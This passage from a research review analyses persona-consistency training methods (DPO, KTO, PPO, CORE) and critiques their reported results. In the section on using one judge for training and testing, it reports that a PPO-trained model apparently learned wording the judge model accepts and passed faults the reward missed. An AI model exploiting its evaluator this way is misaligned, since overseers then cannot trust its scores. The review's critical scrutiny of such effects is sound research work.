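*MoCoRP* mainly proposes a further step, in which one model drafts a reply, an NLI classifier labels how the draft relates to each persona line, and a second model writes the final reply with those labels in its prompt. This changed the scores very little. After DPO, it raised Llama 3's score from 17.35 to 17.78 and lowered Qwen2's from 21.20 to 20.70. The same classifier supplied the labels and scored the replies, which should have favoured the method.

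*ACTOR* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs. For a character from a book, the preferred behaviour is what the character does in the source text. The rejected behaviour has the same length and format but doesn't suit the character. Because DPO might only widen the gap between the probabilities of the two behaviours, the paper adds a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred one.

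Li and colleagues, who developed PAL, also ran a control experiment to test whether DPO helps only because it gives the model more training on human replies. They replaced the DPO stage with further supervised training on the preferred replies alone.

| C.score | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.521 | 0.641 |
| First stage, then more human replies | 0.476 | 0.442 |
| First stage, then DPO | 0.811 | 0.909 |

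Extra human replies lowered the score in both models, so the rejected replies were essential to the gain. The first stage, which trains the model to pick out the relevant persona line as well as to reply, also mattered. Without it, Llama reached only 0.625, hardly more than the 0.611 it scored with no training.

### Consistency or more frequent mentions

PAL's DPO stage raised Llama's C.score by 42%, but human ratings of persona consistency rose less. On a scale from 1 to 3, annotators gave Llama an average of 2.82 with PAL and 2.69 with prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. There are no ratings for PAL without its DPO stage, but prompt tuning is a fair stand-in because its C.score, 0.642, was almost the same as PAL's without DPO. On the Chinese dataset the human ratings were closer, at 2.74 with PAL and 2.68 with prompt tuning.

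Some of the C.score gain may come from using that score to decide when to stop training. Li and colleagues had a reason to stop early, because performance falls again if DPO continues for too long.

Human replies offer a useful yardstick here. Lee and colleagues ran their classifier on the 131,438 replies in ConvAI2's training set and compared each one with its persona lines. They found 83,153 entailments and 10,882 contradictions, and 84% of the pairings were neutral. The average C.score of a human reply is therefore:

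(83,153 − 10,882) ÷ 131,438 ≈ 0.55

Removing every contradiction would raise this score only to about 0.63 (83,153 ÷ 131,438). A model can score higher only by producing more entailments than people do. PAL's 0.909 comes from a different classifier, so the comparison is rough, but the wide gap suggests that the trained model brings up its persona considerably more often than the crowdworkers did.

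The scores in *MoCoRP* support the same conclusion. If they are percentages of reply–line pairings, as their size suggests, human replies would score about 12. All three models already scored above 16 after SFT, and DPO moved their scores further from the human level. The prompts may be partly responsible, since they include an instruction to recall relevant persona traits before answering.

In one example from Takayama and colleagues, the character loves cold weather, works as a consultant, has two brothers and grew up in Wisconsin. When asked about dogs, Llama 2 7B answered after SFT, "no, i am allergic to dogs. i do have two brothers though". After DPO, it answered, "i do not, i have two brothers! i live in wisconsin". The second reply mentions more of the persona, but the question was not about brothers or Wisconsin.

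A low C.score is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that a model uses its persona less or uses it less accurately. Plain fine-tuning on PersonaChat lowered GPT-2's C.score from 0.333 to 0.173, while BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with the human replies, more than doubled. The annotators' consistency rating also fell, from 1.55 to 1.14. As the likelihood argument predicts, the model had learned to sound like a PersonaChat speaker while becoming less consistent with its own persona.

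One exception was GPT-2 on the Chinese dataset, where fine-tuning lowered the C.score slightly, from 0.556 to 0.501, but raised the human rating from 1.39 to 1.99.

### Pairs chosen by automatic scores

Afzoon and colleagues compared PersoDPO with four other models on 1,000 prompts from FoCus. In the table, Coh-UniEval and UE mainly measure coherence, and C.score and P measure use of the persona.

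| Model | Coh-UniEval | C.score | UE | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.37 | −0.31 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| "Qwen2-5B", DPO on format only | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| "Qwen2-5B", PersoDPO | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

PersoDPO beat format-only DPO on three of the four measures. Its lead on the C.score and P suggests that choosing preference pairs by persona scores helps, at least on those same scores. The experiment included no human evaluation to confirm this.

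The paper reports an average coherence score of 0.98 for the format-only model, with a standard deviation of 0.49. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.98 can't have a standard deviation above 0.14. Afzoon and colleagues describe PersoDPO's 0.70 as only slightly lower, which fits poorly with a gap of 0.28. Format-only DPO may still have been more coherent than PersoDPO, but the size of the difference is unknown.

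It is also hard to tell what DPO itself achieved, because the table omits the same model before training. The nearest comparison is Qwen2 7B, whose C.score is 0.37 below the format-only model's, a gap three times the further gain from PersoDPO. Some of this gap may reflect failed replies. Afzoon and colleagues note that failures to follow the required format and length affect the other scores, so a model could improve on a persona measure just by producing valid output more often.

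The size of the trained model is uncertain. The paper calls it Qwen2-5B throughout, but the Qwen2 family has no version with 5 billion parameters. The name may be a mistake for the 0.5B or 1.5B version, either of which would fit the stated reason for choosing it, limited GPU memory. If so, a much smaller model outscored three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That would make the result more impressive but the comparison with Qwen2 7B less informative.

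### Invented details

None of these four DPO experiments counts invented details separately from contradictions. The distinction matters for the Wisconsin character because her persona contains nothing about dogs, so the allergy in the first reply is invented. DPO removed the allergy, but the second reply still includes the equally unsupported claim that she has no dogs. It also states that she lives in Wisconsin, when her persona includes only that she grew up there. An NLI classifier could easily score the second reply higher for mentioning two persona facts, although it contains as many unsupported claims as the first.

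Outside persona dialogue, preference training can substantially reduce hallucination when the labels target it. Factuality-aware DPO, a method from January 2026, cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on general questions from 0.424 to 0.084. A persona version would instead need labels showing whether the persona or the conversation supports each claim.

For well-known characters, hallucination can also mean showing knowledge the character would not have, as when a model playing a medieval knight explains how a smartphone works. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark of such cases, separates two reasons for failure. The model may not identify that the question lies outside the character's knowledge, or it may identify this and answer anyway. Preference pairs seem better suited to the second failure. Preferring a baffled reply over the explanation would teach the model to act on a limit it can already identify.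 In the first failure, the model would have to learn what the knight could know, and a few pairs about smartphones might not teach it that he would not know about potatoes either.

*CRPO* (2026) reports progress on these knowledge limits using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, its method produced significantly fewer hallucinations than supervised fine-tuning. The paper warns that standard reinforcement learning tends to make models fabricate plausible facts. To counter this, its method varies the penalty for moving away from the reference model according to the role's difficulty, so that training doesn't force the model to supply knowledge it lacks about a character.

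## Training experiments on whole conversations

A model that answers one question correctly can still lose track of its persona over sixty lines. Experiments on single replies can't detect this because people wrote all the earlier lines. Two studies train and test models on whole conversations. One trains an 8-billion-parameter model to play a character, and the other trains a 3-billion-parameter model to keep an accurate profile of its user. Both get their best results with PPO.

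### SFT, KTO and PPO in three roles

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the conversations they had simulated with three models playing strangers, students and patients. They first applied SFT to all the lines, consistent or not, then either KTO or PPO. For KTO, they labelled each recorded line good or bad by rounding its consistency score to 1 or 0. For PPO, the judge scored new lines as the model wrote them. They tested each trained model in 40 new conversations, covering ten personas at four conversation lengths. The scores are the share of lines that the judge found consistent with the persona.

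| Role | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The abstract reports that the method "reduces inconsistency by over 55%", but no reduction in the results matches that figure. The closest match is the 58.5% rise in consistency in open conversation (0.981 ÷ 0.619 = 1.585). Inconsistency, the share of lines that the judge rejected, fell by much more:

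| Role | Rise in consistency with PPO | Fall in inconsistency with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 58.5% | 95% (0.381 to 0.019) |
| Student | 20.6% | 97% (0.176 to 0.006) |
| Patient | 37.6% | 72% (0.343 to 0.096) |

The abstract therefore understates the improvement, at least as the judge measured it. But the 58.5% comes from the stranger role, where PPO contributed least. PPO started from the SFT model, which already scored 0.980 for strangers, and added only 0.001. It added 0.168 for students and 0.343 for patients. SFT took about half an hour to train, while PPO took about ten hours on more hardware.

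It is unclear why SFT worked so well in open conversation. The models that wrote the training lines had scored 0.619, 0.871 and 0.955 in this role, so a model that imitates a mixture of them should score somewhere in between. SFT may have made the replies blander, with fewer claims for the judge to reject. In a sample conversation from before the training, the judge passed all five of one persona's lines even though they were bland. The persona is Anaís, a social work student in Chicago, and nearly all her lines are about bringing people together through food. She thanks her partner twice for his interest in her story and repeats his phrase "my culinary creations", though he is the chef.

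KTO left the student and the patient less consistent than SFT had, and less consistent than the untrained model. Abdulhai and colleagues don't explain this. The patient's results by conversation length suggest that errors built up:

| Length of conversation | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.580 | 0.953 |
| 20 lines | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.900 |
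| 40 lines | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.225 | 0.884 |
| 60 lines | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.170 | 0.877 |

Assuming long conversations begin like short ones, the KTO patient's lines after the twentieth averaged about 0.07, so the judge rejected nearly all of them. The PPO patient's lines averaged about 0.86 from the eleventh onwards, with no further decline. This fits the idea that the PPO model learned to recover from mistakes by practising on its own conversations, while KTO learned only from recorded lines. However, SFT also used recorded lines and did not collapse in the same way, so something else must have gone wrong in the KTO training. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with this run than with KTO in general.

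In the other two roles, PPO scored at least 0.97 at every length. Its gains therefore lasted for 60 lines, although there were only ten conversations at each length, all held in a single sitting.

### One judge for training and testing

Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency, scored by the same judge model, as both the training reward and the test. They also planned to score the trained models on line-to-line and question-and-answer consistency, but they report only prompt-to-line scores. They write that human ratings support the improvement, but give no separate figures for the trained models.

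The judge makes mistakes that a model could learn to exploit. In the sample conversations, it rejected student lines that it had just described as fitting the persona. Such a judge should reject some lines from even a perfect student, so the trained student's score of 0.994 suggests that PPO also taught the model what wording the judge accepts. The reward also misses other faults. In one sample, the student writes the teacher's next answer along with its own question, and the judge passes the line.

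The comparison with the untrained model has weaknesses too. The untrained model's scores come from the original, larger set of conversations, while the trained models' scores come from conversations with only ten personas. Those ten already existed and were presumably in the training data, so the test can't show whether the model would be as consistent with a new persona. The appendix also lists the trained model as Llama 3 8B in several places, whereas the untrained one is Llama 3.1 8B. These problems make the exact size of the gain uncertain, though they couldn't plausibly account for a rise from 0.657 to 0.904.

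PPO seems to have done little harm to the model's general abilities. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 22.9% for the untrained one. GPT-4o mini also rated the quality of ten conversations from each role. The patient scored 35% on informativeness and 40% on adaptivity, compared with 72% on both in open conversation. There are no ratings from before training, so the patient may always have been like this, but the reward would also encourage a patient to reveal little and never change.

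Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the risk of penalising justified changes. This risk is more serious in a reward than in a test, because a model trained on the reward learns not to change. A simulated patient who never responds to good therapy is useless for training therapists, as is one who recovers after two kind remarks.

### Deciding when to change a stored fact

Users change, so a system that remembers them must sometimes revise what it first learned. Zhang and colleagues designed CORE to decide, at each turn, whether a remark justifies changing the user's profile. They use "persona" to mean this profile, not a character the model plays.

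CORE divides the profile into slots, such as diet, budget or preferred length of answers. For each slot it stores a probability for every possible value, including "unknown". When the user sends a message, the model scores how strongly it supports each value, or whether it has no bearing on the slot at all. Three numbers summarise these scores:

- relevance is one minus the probability that the message has no bearing on the slot
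- ambiguity is high when the message supports several values about equally
- conflict is high when a relevant message points away from the stored belief

A trained classifier then chooses one of three actions. COMMIT allows the message to change the profile. DEFER leaves the profile unchanged when the message is relevant but unclear, or conflicts with the profile without explanation. IGNORE is for messages that are irrelevant or clearly temporary, such as a request on someone else's behalf.

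After COMMIT, a gate *g* between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the update. It depends on the same three numbers and on how confident the stored belief was. For DEFER and IGNORE, *g* is zero. With Δ_t(v) as the message's support for value v, the new belief is:

b_t(v) ∝ b_{t−1}(v) × exp(*g* × Δ_t(v))

Suppose that CORE is 90% sure a user is vegetarian and gives 10% to "eats meat". Suppose also that three different messages each score −2 for vegetarian and +2 for meat. A system that accepted any of them at full strength would end up only 14% sure that the user is vegetarian. CORE should treat them differently:

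| Message | Action | Gate | Belief in "vegetarian" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need a steak recipe for a guest." | IGNORE | 0 | 90% |
| "I might start eating meat again." | DEFER | 0 | 90% |
| "I eat meat again now." | COMMIT | 0.8 | 27% |

Finally, the model either replies or asks the user to clarify. After the second message, it might ask whether to include meat in future recipes.

Training has two stages. SFT first teaches the model each step from labelled examples. PPO then improves the steps together, using a weighted reward:

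reward = 0.35 × correct action + 0.30 × accurate profile + 0.25 × quality of the reply + 0.10 × appropriate clarification

A quarter of the reward depends on the quality of the reply, and almost two thirds on how the model maintains the profile.

### Ten approaches on one small model

Zhang and colleagues compared CORE with other methods on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. Their main test was ALOE, in which a simulated user reveals preferences over about ten turns. They also used PersonaChat, but there the model had to infer the other speaker's persona, so these results aren't comparable with those from studies where the model plays the persona. GPT-5.1 rated how well each reply suited the user, and the researchers converted its five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

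| Method | PersonaChat | ALOE |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.2 3B without further training* | | |
| Plain prompt | 42.0 | 22.0 |
| Reminder of the persona | 42.9 | 37.7 |
| Reasoning before replying | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Self-critique | 62.4 | 47.0 |
| Retrieval of five past snippets | 53.1 | 32.2 |
| MemoryBank (a lasting text memory) | 59.1 | 72.3 |
| *Llama 3.2 3B with further training* | | |
| SFT | 49.4 | 36.2 |
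| DPO | 51.3 | 64.3 |
| RLPA | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| CORE | 76.5 | 82.9 |
| *Larger models without further training* | | |
| Mistral 7B | 53.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 77.3 |

DPO was far better than SFT on ALOE but only two points better on PersonaChat. It had no clear advantage over methods that don't change the model's weights. Self-critique, in which the model checks its draft against the persona and revises it, scored 11 points higher than DPO on PersonaChat but 17 points lower on ALOE. MemoryBank scored higher than DPO on both. So giving a small model a better record of the user or a chance to revise can help as much as preference training, and either could be combined with it.

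RLPA, from *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025), came closest to CORE. It also uses reinforcement learning with a simulated user. One reward measures how accurately the model infers the user's profile, and the other measures how well the reply fits that inferred profile. The first reward is essential because a reply can fit a mistaken profile perfectly. RLPA and CORE both reward the profile as well as the reply, and they were the best two of the trained methods by a wide margin.

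Model size mattered about as much as training method. Without additional training, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as RLPA on PersonaChat and slightly better on ALOE, so only CORE clearly outperformed it. Zhang and colleagues also applied CORE to a second 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, which scored 72.8 and 79.6. They did not apply it to the 8-billion-parameter model, so their results don't show whether the gain shrinks when the starting model is better.

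Results from another study suggest that it might. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) ran ALOE with 100 hidden personas and Qwen3-8B. With no special method, the model's average rating rose from 2.93 out of 5 on the first turn to 4.70 on the tenth, because it had more of the conversation to work from. With ROSA, a method that adapts the model during the conversation, the rating reached 4.33 by the fourth turn, compared with 3.21 for the ordinary model. By the tenth turn it was 4.99, only 0.29 ahead, so ROSA helped mainly by adapting the model sooner. ROSA learned from ratings by GPT-5.6, which also graded the results, and few real users would rate every reply.

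ALOE is a limited test of long-term memory. *LikeBench* (2025) points out that it covers a single session, describes users with coarse keywords such as "extroverted", and combines everything into one alignment score. A model could score highly and still forget a user's nut allergy a month later, or invent facts about the user.

### What the extra labels contributed

CORE had more supervision than SFT or DPO. Zhang and colleagues prepared about 356,000 labels for ALOE and PersonaChat that mark whether a system should commit, defer or ignore evidence about a slot. A false commit is a change to the profile that the evidence didn't justify. The team also trained versions of the model that had some of this extra information but lacked parts of CORE's mechanism, to find out how much of the gain came from the information.

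| Version | Alignment | False commits | Correct updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 76.2 | 31.8% | 60.8% |
| Extra labels, no stored belief | 79.4 | 22.8% | 64.7% |
| Predicts actions, but they don't change a belief | 80.0 | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| CORE | 82.9 | 11.3% | 71.7% |

The labels alone account for nearly half of the improvement over SFT in both alignment and false commits. The rest required the belief and the actions to work together, which is good evidence that the mechanism contributes to the improvement. But because the labels account for so much of it, the comparison with DPO is uneven. DPO might have done better with pairs built from the same labels, for example by preferring a reply that keeps the user's diet over one that changes it after a single steak recipe.

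The table's caption attributes the results to PERSIST, a separate stress test, but CORE's alignment and update scores are identical to its scores on ALOE. This may be a coincidence, or some figures may come from the wrong benchmark. Plain SFT scores 76.2 in this table, 7 points behind CORE, and 36.2 on ALOE, 47 points behind, so the size of CORE's advantage depends heavily on the test.

### Preferences under pressure

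PERSIST tests whether a system keeps a user's established preferences when later messages cast doubt on them. Each conversation has about 13 turns. In the first three or so, the user makes some preferences clear. The next four contain vague or passing hints. The last six put pressure on a preference through one of six appeals: to authority, what everyone else does, emotion, urgency, a favour owed or a relationship. For example, a user who cares about privacy might mention that all their friends share their location.

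The researchers used 1,200 conversations based on 150 profiles, none of which they had used to train CORE. They measured drift as the average probability that a system assigned to wrong values. For systems that store no probabilities, a separate program estimated the profile.

| System | Kept the preference under pressure | Avoided blind compliance | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 68.4% | 62.8% | 13.8% |
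| RLPA | 71.9% | 66.1% | 12.6% |
| CORE | 80.8% | 76.4% | 10.1% |

CORE's lead was similar for all six tactics. But the team that built CORE also built the test, which rewards keeping the stored preference unless the user clearly changes it, and CORE's training labels reward similar behaviour. CORE still complied with unsupported pressure in almost a quarter of cases.

CORE was also less reliable when the pressure came before the user had established a preference. It then made false commits 20.9% of the time, compared with 11.6% after a preference was in place. RLPA's rate before a preference was established was 31.6%. CORE's difference follows from its design, since it can use conflict with a stored belief as a warning only if it has already stored one.

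Human ratings provide more independent support. Eight evaluators compared matched 12-turn conversations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred CORE in 62 of 96 pairs and RLPA in 22, with 12 ties. CORE was preferred 24 to 4 in conversations with conflicting evidence and 18 to 10 in ordinary ones, though the latter difference could be due to chance. On a five-point scale, CORE scored 0.54 points higher than RLPA for preserving preferences under pressure, but only 0.19 points higher for the general quality of its replies.

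### Clear changes and faint hints

A system could do well on PERSIST by never updating its estimate of a user's preferences, so Zhang and colleagues also tested real changes of preference. When a user stated a lasting change outright, CORE accepted it on the first turn, making the new preference the most probable value. Its probability rose from 58% to 74% and then 82% as the user continued. When the user was tentative at first and then confirmed the change, CORE deferred the update on the first turn and switched on the second.

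These cases may have been fairly easy. In the tentative one, the new preference had a probability of 43% after the first turn. CORE had deferred, which leaves the belief unchanged, so the probability must already have been 43% before the user mentioned the new preference. Overturning a belief with a probability of 95% would take stronger evidence or more turns.

On ALOE, CORE had the right value after 71.7% of the turns where reliable evidence should have changed or confirmed a preference, compared with 68.8% for RLPA. CORE's caution did not make it less accurate than RLPA on ordinary updates, but its advantage was small, and it was still wrong after more than a quarter of these turns.

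Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may be slow to adapt when a user expresses a real change only weakly. This problem is worse because CORE keeps no list of deferred evidence, so it can reconsider an earlier hint only while that part of the conversation is still available. If a user hints at a change every few weeks, CORE could defer each hint and never consider them together.

Accepting every hint would not solve this. If the user is only cooking for guests, the hints erode a true belief, as in the earlier example, and CORE is right to block them. If the user has gradually gone back to eating meat, accepting every hint lets the system detect the change. No gate setting is best for both users when their messages look alike. The obvious solution is to ask the user. In CORE's own results, removing the ability to ask raised the share of cases in which the model failed to seek a needed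 clarification from 18% to 43%.

### Rewriting, steering and selective storage

Other methods change how a system finds, represents or stores personal facts, without training the model on good and bad replies. In *Post Persona Alignment for Multi-Session Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2025), the model reverses the usual order by drafting a reply from the conversation alone before the system retrieves any persona facts. The system then uses the draft to search the stored facts, and the model rewrites the draft to fit the results. In multi-session conversations generated by language models, this improved consistency, variety and relevance to the persona compared with earlier methods.

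Searching with a draft reply could help find relevant facts that a search with the user's question would miss. For example, a draft macaron recipe that includes almond flour matches a note about a nut allergy better than the request for the recipe does. But if the draft contains an invented detail, such as a nurse persona claiming to be an only child, the search may not find the fact that would correct it.

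*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* addresses personas whose views don't fit a stereotype, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. Its method, QuirkyMind, leaves a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters unchanged and trains small added components. One component converts a summary of the persona into vectors that the model processes alongside the text. Training alternates between bringing the model's internal state closer to the person's true answer than to the wrong ones and getting the model to generate that answer.

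The main test was to predict how real people had answered survey questions, given their backgrounds. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 28.8% with an ordinary prompt to 40.7% with the full method. Standard adapters without the special training averaged about 28%, so adding trainable parameters alone was not enough.

The political questions account for much of this gain. Without them, Llama's average gain falls from about 12 points to 8. The results on these questions also look odd. All three models scored exactly 13.8% with the ordinary prompt, and in two of the other conditions the averages and spreads match those of one run at 13.8% and another at about 47%. This could happen if a model gave nearly everyone the same answer and training switched it to a more common one, which would raise accuracy without teaching the model anything about individual personas.

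On PersonaChat, standard adapters were slightly more accurate than QuirkyMind (99.9% against 97.6%), though QuirkyMind's wording was more varied. Steering therefore seems unnecessary for choosing answers that fit a few ordinary facts. The study measured accuracy on set questions rather than contradictions in free conversation, so it doesn't show whether steering would keep a character consistent over sixty lines.

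Assistants with long-term memory also have to choose what to store. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the same topic can matter to one user and not to another. Someone planning a honeymoon needs an assistant to remember travel details for months, while someone who asks once about a train doesn't. The researchers simulated 20 users over 15 to 20 months and limited each memory to 200 entries, usually deleting the oldest first. After each session, a gate determined whether to store anything from it.

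When the gate was given perfect information about which sessions mattered, all three memory systems kept more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly than when they stored everything. The three realistic gates were prompted language models with no special training. Two of them did worse than storing everything, and the third helped only slightly. The simplest gate judged each session on its own, and with Qwen3-14B it discarded 46% of the sessions worth keeping. Discarding a useful session does more harm than storing an unnecessary one, because the lost facts never enter the memory, whereas an unnecessary entry only takes up space.

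The best gate kept a running outline of the user's projects and discarded only 11.5% of the important sessions. But when a long project ended and the user returned to the topic only for occasional quick questions, the outline led the gate to keep treating those sessions as part of the project, and its accuracy on them fell sharply. The simplest gate, which kept no record of earlier sessions, was as accurate after this change in habits as before it. In and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and training the gate through interaction.
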